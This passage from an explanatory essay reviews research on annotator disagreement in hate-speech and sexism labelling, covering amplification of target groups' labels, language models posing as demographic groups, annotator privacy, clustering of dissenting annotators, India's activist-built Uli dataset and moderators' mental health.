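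Mistakes in identifying the target also matter more when one group has all the weight. In about 16 per cent of cases involving posts about Asian people, the detection software classed the target as white people. The filter would then follow white annotators' predicted views and ignore those of Asian annotators. Giving the target group half the weight would limit the effect of such mistakes.

The experiments show that the new model predicts the target group's labels more accurately than its rivals. They do not show that giving priority to the target group makes decisions better, because every model in the comparison used the same weights and the reference labels came from the target group itself. Whether to follow those labels still depends on the arguments from knowledge and from exposure to harm.

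### Why a group average can misdescribe its members

All three systems use facts such as race or gender to predict judgments. Standpoint theorists would expect this to work only roughly, since belonging to a group doesn't by itself give anyone a standpoint. Statisticians also warn against the "ecological fallacy", the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member.

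Suppose 60 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men would call the flower post sexist. That is a large difference between groups, yet someone who guessed each woman's answer from her gender would be wrong about two women in five. Knowing people's gender would raise the share of correct guesses only from 50 to 60 per cent.

An average can also hide disagreement within a group. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) gives the example of a Reddit comment that angrily supports women's right to decide about their own bodies. Four men and four women rated how offensive it was on a five-point scale. The men's ratings were 2, 2, 3 and 3, and the women's were 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both groups average 2.5, but the men nearly agreed while the women's ratings spanned the whole scale. A filter that used the women's average would match none of their individual ratings.

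Group averages are still useful. By Condorcet's arithmetic, a majority of 25 randomly chosen women would call the flower post sexist about 85 per cent of the time, and a majority of 25 men only about 15 per cent. Gender is therefore a good predictor of how a large panel will vote, even though it is a poor predictor of any one person's answer. A system can likewise estimate the target group's overall view even if it predicts individuals badly, provided that it has enough members' labels to learn from and that the groups differ on the posts in question.

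### Do demographics predict judgments?

In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues tested whether demographics help a model that already learns from each annotator's past ratings. They used 22,360 of the comments that Gordon and Fleisig had used, with ratings from 5,002 people. Their starting model had a separate component for each annotator. They then added components shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they shuffled the annotators into random groups of the same sizes.

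Models with real groups did no better than models with random ones. For women's ratings, macro-F1 (out of 100) was 62.23 without groups, 62.25 with real gender groups and 62.41 with random ones. No difference between models was statistically significant for any of the four characteristics.

The test made it hard for demographic information to improve predictions, because once a model has seen 20 of a woman's ratings, her gender may add little. The researchers also didn't test race or match annotators to comments about their own group. They expected group information to help more when annotators rated comments about their own group, which is the situation that matters for amplification.

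In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) later removed the first difficulty by testing a model on people whose ratings were not in its training data. They trained Llama 3, a language model with eight billion parameters, on five datasets from 2,614 American annotators in total. The datasets covered offensiveness, politeness, intimacy, sentiment and the safety of chatbot conversations.

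When the same annotators appeared in training and testing, adding their age, gender, race and education improved the predictions, but adding an identification number for each annotator improved them much more. For new annotators, adding demographics barely improved on predictions from the text alone.

The researchers explained the contrast by comparing people with rare and common combinations of characteristics. In the offensiveness data, only one of the 262 annotators was a Black man in his sixties with a college degree, whereas 17 were white women in their fifties with a college degree. Demographics helped the model mainly with people whose combination was unique. The model had apparently learned to identify that one man from his description and predict his ratings, but had learned little about how Black men, or people in their sixties, rate comments in general.

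Part of Fleisig's improvement is in doubt because the module may have learned to recognise individual annotators. Each annotator rated about 20 comments, and the researchers divided the data by comment, so many annotators must have appeared in both training and testing. More than 91 per cent of the combinations of demographic and survey answers belonged to a single annotator, so the module could have used them almost like names. Race alone left the error in predicting an individual rating at 0.88, the same as with no information about the annotator, and gender alone raised it to 1.0.

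Other evidence weighs against the idea that Fleisig's module improved by recognising individual annotators. Adding each annotator's identification number made it slightly worse, with an error of 0.92, though this may only mean that it handles arbitrary numbers badly. A version given only each annotator's race, social media use and opinion on whether toxic comments were a problem had an error of 0.79, as low as the version with full demographics. On average, 31 annotators shared each combination of these answers, so most people would have been harder to recognise. Testing the module on new annotators would show how much of the improvement remains.

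Gordon and colleagues' results also suggest that individual habits matter more than groups. When they removed the information about individuals and kept only the groups, the average error rose from 0.61 to 0.81. The ordinary classifier's error was 0.90, so groups alone produced about a third of the improvement, and some of that may have come from rare combinations of groups.

Gupta's model can't identify individuals in this way because it is given only each annotator's racial group, one of four. But Gupta and colleagues did not try random groups as a control, so the model's advantage over the others may come partly from its design. Repeating the experiment with annotators shuffled among the groups would take little effort and would show how much of the advantage depends on the real groups, which is the most important remaining question about the model.

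Studies of sexism labels have had mixed results too. In a pilot study, *Revisiting Annotation of Online Gender-Based Violence* (Abercrombie, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2024), crowd workers relabelled part of a widely used dataset and answered two established psychological questionnaires. Their labels seemed to be related to their ethnicity but not to their attitudes. *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes* (2024), a follow-up with two datasets, did find a link with attitudes. People with stronger right-wing authoritarian traits, such as deference to authority and convention, labelled more items as sexist, while people who favoured hierarchies between groups or held modern forms of sexist belief labelled fewer.

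If the two groups erred, they did so in opposite directions, even though many people would call both conservative. A project that recorded only its annotators' politics could miss both tendencies because they would partly cancel out. The follow-up also found that some information about annotators could help a language model classify posts, but too much made it perform worse.

### Language models posing as members of a group

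A developer with no labels from a group could ask a chatbot to answer as one of its members, at almost no cost and apparently without recruiting anyone. Orlikowski and colleagues cite an argument by Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson that language models should not replace human participants, because they can misrepresent identity groups and flatten the differences within them.

Occhipinti and colleagues measured how far such imitations differ from real people. They gave 23 openly available language models texts that people had already rated for offensiveness, politeness or intimacy. Each model rated a text once with no instructions about identity and again with a description such as "Black" or "woman". The researchers recorded the probability each model assigned to each of the five possible answers and compared these probabilities with the answers of real annotators from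 that group.

The score depends on how far the model's probabilities would have to move along the scale to match the real answers. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the model and the people are at opposite ends. On the comment about women's rights, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama scored 0.67 when it answered as a woman. It put 84 per cent of its probability on "not offensive at all", which two of the four women chose, and almost none on "very offensive", which one woman chose.

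Without a description of the annotator, the models matched white, college-educated annotators best. Adding a description made little difference on average to models trained to follow instructions, as nearly all chatbots are. But descriptions such as "white" and "man" brought these models slightly closer to the people described, while "Black", "Asian" and "woman" moved them further away.

The harm was greatest for offensiveness. Telling a model to answer as a Black person reduced its match with Black annotators by 0.074, equivalent to moving 30 per cent of its answers one step further from what Black annotators said. For Black women, the reduction was 0.087.

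The next table shows why. The first column of figures gives how far each group's average offensiveness rating was from the average for all annotators, on a scale from 0 to 1. The second gives how far the description moved the instruction-trained models.

| Group | Real difference from the overall average | Change when the model posed as the group |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
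| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |

Black annotators found the comments more offensive than average, but the models exaggerated the difference by about half. Women's ratings were almost the same as everyone's, yet the models rated the comments as noticeably more offensive when prompted to answer as women. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the descriptions activate a stereotype of how the group reacts. A developer who used such a model to give women's judgments more weight would instead give more weight to the model's stereotype of women.

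For models not yet trained to follow instructions, however, a description improved the match with every group, although their overall match was worse to begin with. This suggests that instruction training causes the problem. Larger models matched human ratings better overall but did not respond any better to descriptions. The largest had 70 billion parameters, and the study did not include the strongest commercial models, so the result may not hold for them. It would still be unwise to assume that a better chatbot imitates a group more faithfully without checking its output against labels from real members.

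Such a check requires labels from some members of the group, so simulating their answers still involves recruiting people, as does training a model. Fleisig and colleagues recommend using their model to find the posts that most need a community's judgment, and then asking the community. A wrong prediction then wastes a little of someone's time or misses a post that nobody would have sent to the community anyway. If posts are instead removed based on the prediction, community members are credited with a judgment they may disagree with.

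### The privacy of annotators

A project normally has to know who belongs to a group before it can give that group's labels more weight, but annotators may have good reasons not to say. Gordon and colleagues point out that sexual orientation is highly private but may be necessary for choosing a jury. Fleisig and colleagues add that members of a group may be in danger if they identify themselves in a country that persecutes the group.

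Annotators can still be identifiable after their names are removed. Someone who knows that a Black man in his sixties with a college degree worked on the offensiveness dataset could find the only matching entry and read every rating he gave. In four of the five datasets that Orlikowski and colleagues used, the ten most common combinations of characteristics all belonged to white annotators. Marginalised annotators, whose judgments a project most wants to amplify, are therefore often the easiest to identify.

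Jury learning carries a further risk because it predicts what a particular person would say about comments they have never seen. Anyone who identified an annotator could use the model to guess that person's opinions on many subjects. These guesses could harm the annotator even if they were wrong.

European law restricts the collection of such data. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation bars organisations from processing information about ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, health and sexual orientation, among other things, unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. Consent has to be freely given, which is doubtful if annotators lose the work by refusing. A project would have a stronger legal position if it let people skip these questions without losing pay, though it would then know less about who had been outvoted.

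One way to reduce the risk of identifying annotators is to collect less information about them. Gupta's model uses only broad racial groups, which makes individuals harder to pick out, although race is still sensitive information. Gordon and colleagues suggest looking into differential privacy, a family of techniques that add random noise so that a model reveals little about any one person. The noise tends to obscure small groups most, so it could weaken the signal that amplification depends on.

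Another way is to ask annotators about their experience instead of their identity. Fleisig's survey questions about online habits and toxic comments reduced the error in predicting individual ratings from 0.88 to 0.79, as did the demographic questions. The most useful question was whether the person thought toxic comments were a problem. Most people would probably rather answer that than state their sexual orientation. Answers about experience are also closer to what matters in standpoint theory.

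The survey can only partly replace demographic questions. The three-question version that matched the full demographic set still included a question about race. Survey answers can also identify someone if a project collects enough of them; 91 per cent of the combinations were unique. And a developer who wants to know how women rate the flower post can't tell which annotators are women from a question about social media use. Some researchers instead group annotators by how they label, without asking who they are.

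## Finding dissenting annotators without knowing who they are

Few datasets include enough information about their annotators to show which groups were outvoted. Of the 135 hate speech datasets that Wang and colleagues surveyed, only six reported annotators' sexual orientation and only three reported their politics. Without this information, a developer can still look for annotators who repeatedly disagree with the rest in the same way.

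The simplest method describes each annotator with a few numbers. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) does this for 348 people who each labelled about 57 English tweets as sexist or not sexist. The share of tweets that each person called sexist ranged from 10.5 to 93 per cent, and each person's agreement with the majority ranged from 43.5 to 100 per cent.

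These numbers measure how strict annotators are, not what they object to. Two annotators could each flag 30 per cent of a set of tweets without flagging any of the same ones, if one objects only to insults and the other only to compliments like the flower post. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, 2026) describes the same problem for groups. If women find one comment toxic and men find another toxic, pooling the ratings of both comments makes the two groups look alike.

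*Beyond Majority Voting* avoids this by comparing annotators text by text. It calculates kappa for each pair of annotators on the texts they both labelled, treats one minus kappa as the distance between them, and groups people who are close together. Eleven people who had labelled Nigerian Pidgin texts fell into three groups. There were three because the method makes as many groups as the smallest number of labels on any text, regardless of how the annotators' opinions differ. The study also tested its predictions against majority labels, so its gains are evidence that grouping annotators helps to predict the majority view, but not that it helps to predict the views of people who were outvoted.

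### Clustering judgments in "Voices in a Crowd"

Vitsakis, Parekh and Konstas (2024), in *Voices in a Crowd*, looked for groups of annotators by training a model to predict each annotator's label for each sentence. The model received the sentence and an identification number for the annotator, but nothing about the annotator's age, politics or education. It turned each pair of sentence and annotator into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for pairs it treated alike. The researchers compressed each list to two numbers, so that each pair became a point on a plane, and used a standard algorithm to divide the points into clusters. They looked up the politics and education of the people behind each cluster only after forming the clusters.

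They call a cluster that reflects a group's perspective a "voice". Each cluster contains judgments rather than people, so the same annotator can appear in several, perhaps siding with one set of people about transgender athletes and with another about the coronavirus. This fits the idea that insight depends on the subject, but it makes it harder to say whose voice a cluster represents.

Their two datasets concern news bias and global warming, not hate speech. In the first, 784 crowd workers judged whether sentences from news articles were biased. Of these, 44.3 per cent leaned left, 29.1 per cent were in the centre and 26.7 per cent leaned right. In the second, 398 people responded to statements about global warming. Of these, 46 per cent were Democrats and 21.2 per cent were Republicans.

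Vitsakis and colleagues tried six kinds of model, with several ways of compressing and clustering the results. The best model encoded the sentence and the annotator's number separately, then let each influence the representation of the other. On the news sentences, it predicted individual labels with an F1 of 0.72 and produced 19 clusters. They counted a cluster as matching a demographic if its make-up differed from the whole pool's by more than 10 percentage points. Seven of the 19 clusters matched on politics and four on education. In the global warming data, six of 15 clusters matched on politics and three on education.

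Even the best version mostly found clusters that corresponded to neither characteristic. These clusters may reflect experiences that nobody recorded, or nothing in particular. Some of the matches could be due to chance. If the 784 workers were divided at random into 19 groups of about 41, roughly a third of the groups would differ from the pool by more than 10 points on at least one political category. This comparison is rough because the real clusters contain judgments rather than workers, and each may draw on many more than 41 people. Shuffling the political labels among annotators and counting the matches again would give a proper baseline.

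The clusters also look more distinct than they were in the model's own representations. Vitsakis and colleagues measured separation with the silhouette score, which is 1 when every point is far closer to its own cluster than to any other, and about 0 when the clusters overlap. The score was 0.01 before compression and 0.53 after. The compression method, UMAP, keeps similar points together but can exaggerate the gaps between groups. Another method, PCA, separated the clusters just as well (0.54), but only about 15 per cent of them matched on politics, so a well-separated cluster is not necessarily a social group.

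### A minority that leaned right

Vitsakis and colleagues describe three of the news clusters in detail, including one they call a minority voice. Right-leaning annotators made 51 per cent of the judgments in that cluster, nearly twice their share of the pool. One sentence marked as biased in the cluster reported that violent attacks had killed at least 25 transgender or gender-nonconforming people in the United States in a year. The researchers found no obviously biased words in it.

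The right-leaning annotators were outnumbered in this pool, but they were not marginalised on the subject of violence against transgender people. A system that gave extra weight to every minority cluster would have strengthened their objection to a report about a group with much less power. Pandya's minority rule, which gives each post its least popular label, has the same weakness. Clustering makes the dissent easier to find but doesn't fix this.

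The example is weaker evidence about political groups than it looks. Vitsakis and colleagues write that the sentence was not marked as biased in a cluster where 64 per cent of the judgments came from the left, but the examples in their preprint appear to show that it was marked as biased there too. Some annotators may also have objected to the sentence's source, an advocacy group called the Human Rights Campaign, without disputing the deaths.

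Another of the three clusters was almost evenly divided, with 37 per cent of judgments from the centre, 32 from the left and 31 from the right. Vitsakis and colleagues also call this cluster a minority voice, but it contains both answers to the same sentence, in which a BBC presenter says it is unfair for transgender women to compete in sport against women born female. Amplifying the cluster would therefore amplify two opposite opinions.

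Even better clustering could not show why a group of annotators disagrees with the majority. Suppose 80 of 100 annotators flag a set of posts containing a racial slur and the other 20 don't. The 20 might be Black annotators who recognise friendly uses of the word, or racists who don't mind hostile ones. If the labels are the same in both cases, a method that uses only the labels must treat both groups the same way, so someone has to read the posts to tell them apart.

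Interpreting the clusters also takes judgment. One global warming cluster was 66 per cent Republican and unusually well educated. Vitsakis and colleagues thought its members seemed well informed, partly because they agreed with a technical-sounding statement that the oil sands produce just 0.001 per cent of global greenhouse emissions. The true share is roughly a hundred times higher. A developer who gave these annotators extra weight for their apparent expertise would have done so partly because they agreed with a false claim.

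### Careless mistakes or different thresholds

Before giving a dissenting group more weight, a developer also needs reason to think its members meant the labels they gave. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, looked for such a reason in HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts. Three crowd workers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and highlighted the words that led to their choice.

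Annotators disagreed on nearly half the posts. In 42.6 per cent of the test-set disagreements, they all thought the post was at least offensive and differed only over whether it was hate speech. An even split across the three possible pairs of labels would have put about a third of disagreements in this group, so disagreements were moderately concentrated there.

The highlighted words help show whether these annotators were paying attention. For each pair of annotators, Muhumuza and colleagues divided the number of words both had highlighted by the number at least one had highlighted. If one highlights "vermin" and "out" and the other "vermin" and "home", they share one word of three and score 0.33. Among pairs who chose different labels, 58.2 per cent scored above 0.5, and some had highlighted exactly the same words. The average overlap did not differ significantly between pairs who disagreed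 (0.586) and pairs who agreed (0.568).

This is good evidence that the dissenters had read the post. They seem to have noticed the same words as the other annotators but drawn the line between offence and hatred in a different place. It is weaker evidence against other kinds of error, because almost anyone would notice a slur, even someone who had misunderstood the definition of hate speech. Muhumuza and colleagues accept that with three annotators per post they cannot rule out noise, or tell a cultural difference from a personal one.

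Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos examined how many annotators are needed to make such distinctions. They measured each post's polarisation, or how far its ratings form separate peaks, and then checked every possible group of at least three of its annotators. On some posts with about five ratings each, such as 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5, every such group was polarised, so no division of the annotators could explain the polarisation. In two datasets with 70 or more ratings per item, at least one group was always free of polarisation. That contrast mostly reflects the number of ratings, since among 70 people choosing from a few answers, at least three must give the same one. The more useful finding is that linking polarisation reliably to particular groups took up to 20 annotators per comment. Across four datasets, gender and race consistently explained part of the polarisation.

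Muhumuza and colleagues also tested whether different training could preserve the outvoted labels. They trained one BERT model on majority labels, a second on soft labels, and a third with a separate component for each of 106 annotators, then averaged the components' predictions. The table gives percentages, and accuracy means agreement with the majority label.

| | Majority labels | Soft labels | Separate annotators |
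|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on undisputed posts | 80.1 | 80.2 | 82.6 |
| Accuracy on disputed posts | 57.9 | 57.7 | 54.5 |
| Accuracy on disputed posts labelled offensive | 45.4 | 46.2 | 24.5 |
| Disputed posts where the model matched a minority label | 29.1 | 30.8 | 30.7 |
| Average confidence in wrong answers on hate-or-offensive disputes | 71.0 | 64.8 | 49.5 |

They report that all three models stayed about 70 per cent aligned with the majority on disputed posts, but that figure seems to count every prediction that matched no minority label. Based on the accuracy scores, 55 to 58 per cent of predictions matched the majority, and the other 12 to 15 per cent matched none of the annotators. Either way, neither remedy made the models noticeably more likely to agree with a dissenter.

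Whether a minority share of 30 per cent is too low depends on the aim. A model that copied one of the three annotators at random would match the dissenter's label on a third of the posts that split two to one, so the models represented dissenters almost in proportion to their votes. That share would still be too low for a target group whose judgment deserved more than proportional weight, but HateXplain does not record which dissenters belonged to such a group.

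Falling accuracy on disputed posts is also hard to interpret, because the test counts the majority label as correct on the very posts where Muhumuza and colleagues doubt it. They also acknowledge that averaging the 106 components lets the majority outvote the dissenters a second time. The third model's one practical advantage was its lower confidence when it was wrong, which a platform could use to send disputed posts to people. Some of that lower confidence comes automatically from averaging many different predictions.

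### Who decides which dissent counts

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the problem has to be fixed earlier, when projects design their forms and recruit annotators. They suggest replacing the choice between "hateful" and "offensive" with a scale of harm, and having members of the targeted communities review posts about them. They would make this work voluntary and properly paid, with content warnings and mental-health support. They leave open who legitimately represents a community.

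Clustering doesn't answer that question, though it can make a developer's answer look like a finding from the data. Someone chooses how many clusters to make, which demographics to compare them with and which cluster to amplify. If developers choose which cluster to amplify after seeing the labels, they can pick the one they agree with. They could instead commit beforehand to a test, such as whether the cluster does better than the majority on coded slurs with a known meaning. For posts without a checkable meaning, they could ask members of the target group to read examples from each cluster without telling them which cluster was outvoted. Bright's worry about people who choose in advance which opinions count would still apply, but outsiders could at least see how the developers chose.

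The choice is hardest when two marginalised groups disagree. The sentence about transgender women in sport affects women athletes and transgender women, and transgender women athletes belong to both groups. Suppose that 70 per cent of transgender annotators would flag a post making the presenter's argument, and 20 per cent of other women would (the figures are invented). Three possible rules would each settle the dispute without anyone considering what it is about. With equal weights, the average is 45 per cent, so a filter with a 50 per cent threshold lets the post through. The filter removes the post if either group can flag it alone, and lets it through if either group can clear it alone.

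It would be better to first ask a narrower question, such as whether a post calling transgender women perverts is hateful. The groups may agree on that even if they disagree about who should compete in women's races. Where they still disagree, a platform can compare what each group could lose. Transgender women may face more hostility if a disputed post stays up, while women athletes may lose the chance to argue about their sport's rules if it comes down. Measures short of removal, such as not recommending the post to people who don't follow its author, would reduce both losses.

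Some disputes will remain after all of this, and standpoint theory offers limited help with them. Each group may understand its own situation better than outsiders do, but that doesn't make either group an authority on how to balance their interests. People from both groups, including those who belong to both, should help write the rule. The platform should then publish the rule as its own decision, not as what "the community" wants, and report how each group's annotators labelled such posts.

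### Deleting or impersonating a minority

A developer can also use these methods to find dissenters and remove them. Vitsakis and colleagues warn that someone might delete minority perspectives to improve a model's general performance. The temptation is strong because dissenting labels are harder to predict, so a model scores higher on a test set without them.

A project can exclude dissenting annotators without any ill will. Suppose it drops everyone who agrees with the majority on fewer than 65 per cent of posts. This rule catches people who click "yes" or "no" at random, since they agree about half the time, but it also removes a careful annotator who sees 40 per cent of the posts differently. Showing people some posts twice would distinguish the two, because the careful annotator would answer more consistently. The project could also publish how many annotators it dropped and keep their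 labels in a separate file, so that others can check whether those annotators had anything in common.

Vitsakis and colleagues cite *Targeting the Source* (Gaci, Benatallah and colleagues, 2023) as an example of the opposite use, amplifying marginalised groups. But its method selects texts, not annotators. It uses a language model's probabilities, attention and representations of words to find stereotypes the model has already learned. It then finds training texts that mention the same stereotypes and either removes those texts or adds further examples to the data. Gaci and colleagues report that this reduced bias more than existing techniques in three tasks, including sentiment analysis and question answering.

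This sort of curation could complement amplification but cannot replace it. Removing sentences that call women delicate might make a model less likely to repeat the idea, but it wouldn't restore the labels of the two women who objected to the flower post. If the data was meant for training a sexism filter, it would also remove examples the filter needs. Someone also has to decide what counts as a stereotype, which again raises the question of whose judgment to use.

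Removing text about one group can harm another. Zheng, Guerrerio and colleagues (2026), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, trained two small language models on versions of Wikipedia from which they had removed or altered sentences about particular groups. Stereotyping of the chosen group usually fell, but stereotyping of others sometimes rose. When they removed sentences that stereotyped men, one model stereotyped women more, and when they removed every sentence mentioning Muslims, it stereotyped Christians more. The researchers appear to have used a single random seed, so chance may explain some of the shifts. Still, a developer who edits data to help one group should measure the effect on other groups.

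Amplification also gives people a reason to pose as members of a minority. If a group's labels count triple, ten impostors have as much influence as thirty ordinary annotators. A project that relies on demographic forms can at least ask a community organisation to vouch for its recruits. If a project amplifies clusters instead, impostors only need to label alike and don't have to lie about who they are.

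Clustering by agreement would probably find annotators who coordinate their answers more easily than the people they displace. The Muslim volunteers in the Brexit study had an average kappa of 0.58 with one another when labelling hate speech, which *Beyond Majority Voting* would treat as a distance of 0.42. People working from a shared answer sheet would have a distance of zero and form the tightest cluster in the data. Near-perfect agreement on difficult posts is therefore a reason for suspicion, although well-trained annotators applying detailed guidelines can also come close to it. Giving each annotator a random selection of posts, some of them new, would make an answer sheet less useful. It would not stop campaigners who share a simple rule, such as accepting every post that attacks transgender people, and a developer would discover such a rule only by reading the posts they had accepted.

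## Activists build their own dataset of online abuse

Developers who search existing labels for dissent are limited to questions that somebody else wrote. In India, a group of activists helped write the questions as well as answer them. *The Uli Dataset* (Arora, Jinadoss and colleagues, 2023) describes how the activists labelled about 23,000 tweets in Hindi, Tamil and Indian English for gendered abuse, meaning abuse of women and LGBTQIA+ people. Two Indian organisations, Tattle Civic Tech and the Centre for Internet and Society, wanted the labels for Uli, a browser plugin that hides abusive posts from its user.

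### Writing the questions with the annotators

Between July and October 2021, the team held interviews and group discussions with more than thirty activists and researchers working on gender and minority rights in South Asia. Few of them worried about excessive filtering. They accepted that the tool might hide too much of some kinds of speech because they wanted it to catch abuse that platforms leave up when it breaks no rule. This is reasonable for a plugin, since a harmless post that Uli hides from one user is still visible to everyone else. A low threshold therefore does much less damage than it would in a platform's own filter.

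The team used a list of slurs supplied by the activists to find tweets. It also collected tweets by known abusers and replies to prominent women, for a total of 1.3 million. Existing classifiers then scored each tweet. For English and Hindi, the team took half of its 8,000 tweets from the middle of the range, where the classifiers' scores were inconclusive or conflicting, and 400 from the lowest tenth, so the activists also saw some posts that the software had rated harmless.

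Four members of the team, who belonged to marginalised genders, spent three months labelling small batches and drafting guidelines. Tattle's *Making of Uli* (2022), a newsletter from this period, describes how hard it was to write a "standard" definition for an algorithm while still capturing users' lived experience. The activists joined once agreement within the team exceeded 0.3, a low threshold. They worked in pairs, labelled a hundred posts, discussed their disagreements, and repeated this two or three times. This process resembles the exchange of reasons that Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend.

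These discussions changed the form. The team had removed usernames, so annotators couldn't see whom a reply addressed, and each imagined a different context. "Nobody wants to hear from you" (an invented example) could be a quarrel between two men or part of a campaign against a woman. The team therefore split its question about gendered abuse in two, and the final form asked:

- Is the post gendered abuse even if its target is not a person of marginalised gender or sexuality?
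- Is it gendered abuse if its target is such a person?
- Does it use explicit or aggressive language?

The first question was meant for openly misogynistic remarks, such as claims that women can't do a job. The second was broader, because the activists counted any hate speech against a woman or LGBTQIA+ person as gendered abuse, even if the words had nothing to do with gender.

The paper's final list of questions gives the broader definition for the first question, probably by mistake, since this contradicts its earlier explanation. Some annotators may have been confused too. About a thousand times, an annotator answered yes to the first question and no to the second, which makes little sense if the second is broader. Two annotators gave more than 600 of these answers.

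### Sixteen annotators, and usually one label per post

Twenty annotators started and sixteen stayed to the end, six for Hindi and five each for English and Tamil. Most were active in research or campaigning on gender and sexuality, and all identified as being on the LGBTQIA+ spectrum. At least a third were from vulnerable religious or caste backgrounds, either Muslim or Dalit (people whom the caste system treated as "untouchable"). The annotators belonged to marginalised groups and had worked with others against abuse, although most lived in large cities.

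The table gives agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, and the macro-F1 of the better of two models.

| | English | Hindi | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts labelled | 7,638 | 7,714 | 7,914 |
| Share labelled by one person only | 79% | 79% | 81% |
| Agreement: abuse whoever the target is | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Agreement: abuse if the target is of marginalised gender | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Agreement: explicit or aggressive | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
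| F1: abuse whoever the target is | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| F1: abuse if the target is of marginalised gender | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| F1: explicit or aggressive | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

The activists had similar aims, shared guidelines and practice in pairs, but they still disagreed a good deal. In every language, they agreed least on the second question, which asked them to imagine a target.

Four posts in five had only one annotator, so there were no labels to aggregate. Nobody could outvote that annotator, but the label depended on who happened to receive the post. One English annotator found 958 posts abusive if aimed at a person of marginalised gender, and considered 57 per cent of them abusive only in that case. For another, the share was one in 280. They read different posts, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

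Arora and colleagues published each annotator's labels without names. They trained their models on the posts with one label and tested them on the posts with several, using majority vote. If two other annotators outvoted an activist, her label was therefore dropped from the test, just as it would be in an ordinary project. In English, 484 of the 1,603 posts with several labels had only two, and the researchers don't explain how they settled ties.

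The better model, XLM-T, had already learned from a large collection of tweets. IndicBERT, which specialises in Indian languages, scored no higher than 0.44 on any of the English questions. As with Waseem's activists, these scores measure how predictable the labels were. No crowd workers labelled the same tweets, so the study can't show whether experience of abuse made the labels better.

### What Uli has become

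By 2026 the labelled tweets were only part of the project. Tattle's *What is Uli* (2026) describes an "umbrella project" that includes plugins, a dataset of slurs and workshops on online abuse. The workshops had reached more than 500 people in schools, colleges and other organisations within six months. Tattle was also redesigning the website and trying to extend Uli to mobile phones. According to Tattle's *Updates with Project Tag*, since January 2025 users have been able to download slurs that other users contributed, once the slurs have been approved.

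The slur list was always central to the plugin. Tattle's *Privacy Preserving Features of Uli* (2022) explains that the plugin matched slurs on the user's own computer, while the classifier for gendered abuse was optional because it had to send tweets to a server. A word list protects privacy better, but it can't detect the post comparing women to flowers, and it will hide a reclaimed slur along with a hostile one. Mozilla Foundation's *Expanded Indian Language Data Set Mitigates Hate Speech Online in India, Elsewhere* reports that activists and feminist groups have since added notes on each slur's meaning, usage and severity. Safety teams also use the project's data to find harmful posts in Indian languages, so the activists' knowledge may affect many people who never install the plugin.

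### Religious comments without a religious category

Recruiting annotators from the affected groups achieves less if they cannot influence the categories. Rifat, Safir and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Annotation, and Meaning-Making*, studied a Bangladeshi project that labelled 6,046 YouTube comments about violent incidents, most of them involving Hindus and Muslims. Three of the six annotators were Hindu and three were Muslim, but all came from the computer science department of one university.

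They scored each comment from 0 (peaceful) to 4 (a call to kill or attack). The project leaders had taken four of the five categories from a 1990 paper on cultural violence and derived the fifth from a computer analysis of the comments. None of the categories concerned religion, although the team had used religious keywords to find the comments. The leaders had not consciously worked with a "faith" category because they were unsure how to validate one.

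In a three-hour group discussion, the annotators disagreed about whether "May Allah destroy them" was a conventional curse or an endorsement of violence, and the guidelines didn't help them decide. One annotator looked up unfamiliar Islamic terms on one or two websites, and the project consulted no Hindu or Muslim scholars. The annotators disagreed on more than 1,200 comments, about a fifth of the total, and the leaders generally settled these by majority.

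Rifat and colleagues conclude that relying on a secular idea of objectivity excluded knowledge the task needed, and they recommend adding religious categories. Their criticism is convincing in the case of the curse. But they didn't test the remedy, and religious expertise would not settle every case. One comment told women journalists to wear the hijab. A Muslim woman scored it 3, for oppression, because what she wore was her right. A cleric might have called it good advice. If a project recorded the religious meaning separately from the pressure on women, it could consult the cleric without letting him overrule her.

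Muslim annotators also rated some anti-Hindu comments as more violent than Hindu annotators did. Rifat and colleagues suggest that the Muslim annotators overcompensated. The Hindu annotators may equally have held back, since everyone was trying to keep "personal biases" out of their labels. Telling annotators to be objective may suppress the reactions they were recruited for.

### Psychological harm

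A Hindu annotator on that project said they "felt horrible" reading hatred towards Hindus. Most measurements of such harm come from professional content moderators. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) surveyed moderators in several countries and compared a smaller American group with data labellers and technical support staff who didn't expect to see distressing material. The table shows how many people passed the cut-off for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) or depression.

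| | International moderators (166) | US moderators (19) | US labellers and support staff (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTSD, by questionnaire | 25.9% | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| PTSD, by clinical interview | No interviews | 5.3% | 0% |
| Depression, by questionnaire | 48.5% | 42.1% | 30.8% |

Interviewers diagnosed PTSD in one of the 19 American moderators, whereas the questionnaire suggested that five had it. Surveys that rely on questionnaires alone may therefore overstate how many moderators have the disorder. Interviewers still found more severe symptoms among moderators than in the comparison group, and moderators were about eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder. With groups this small, that ratio could mean six moderators against one person in the comparison group.

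The number of hours that the international moderators spent on distressing material didn't significantly predict their symptoms. But the analysis adjusted for how much intrusive memories of the work distressed them. If longer exposure makes those memories worse, the adjustment would hide some of the effect of exposure. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, did find a link between exposure and distress among 160 moderators at one company. Those who saw distressing content daily scored 4.7 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it least often. People who are already distressed may find more content upsetting, so this doesn't prove that exposure caused the distress.

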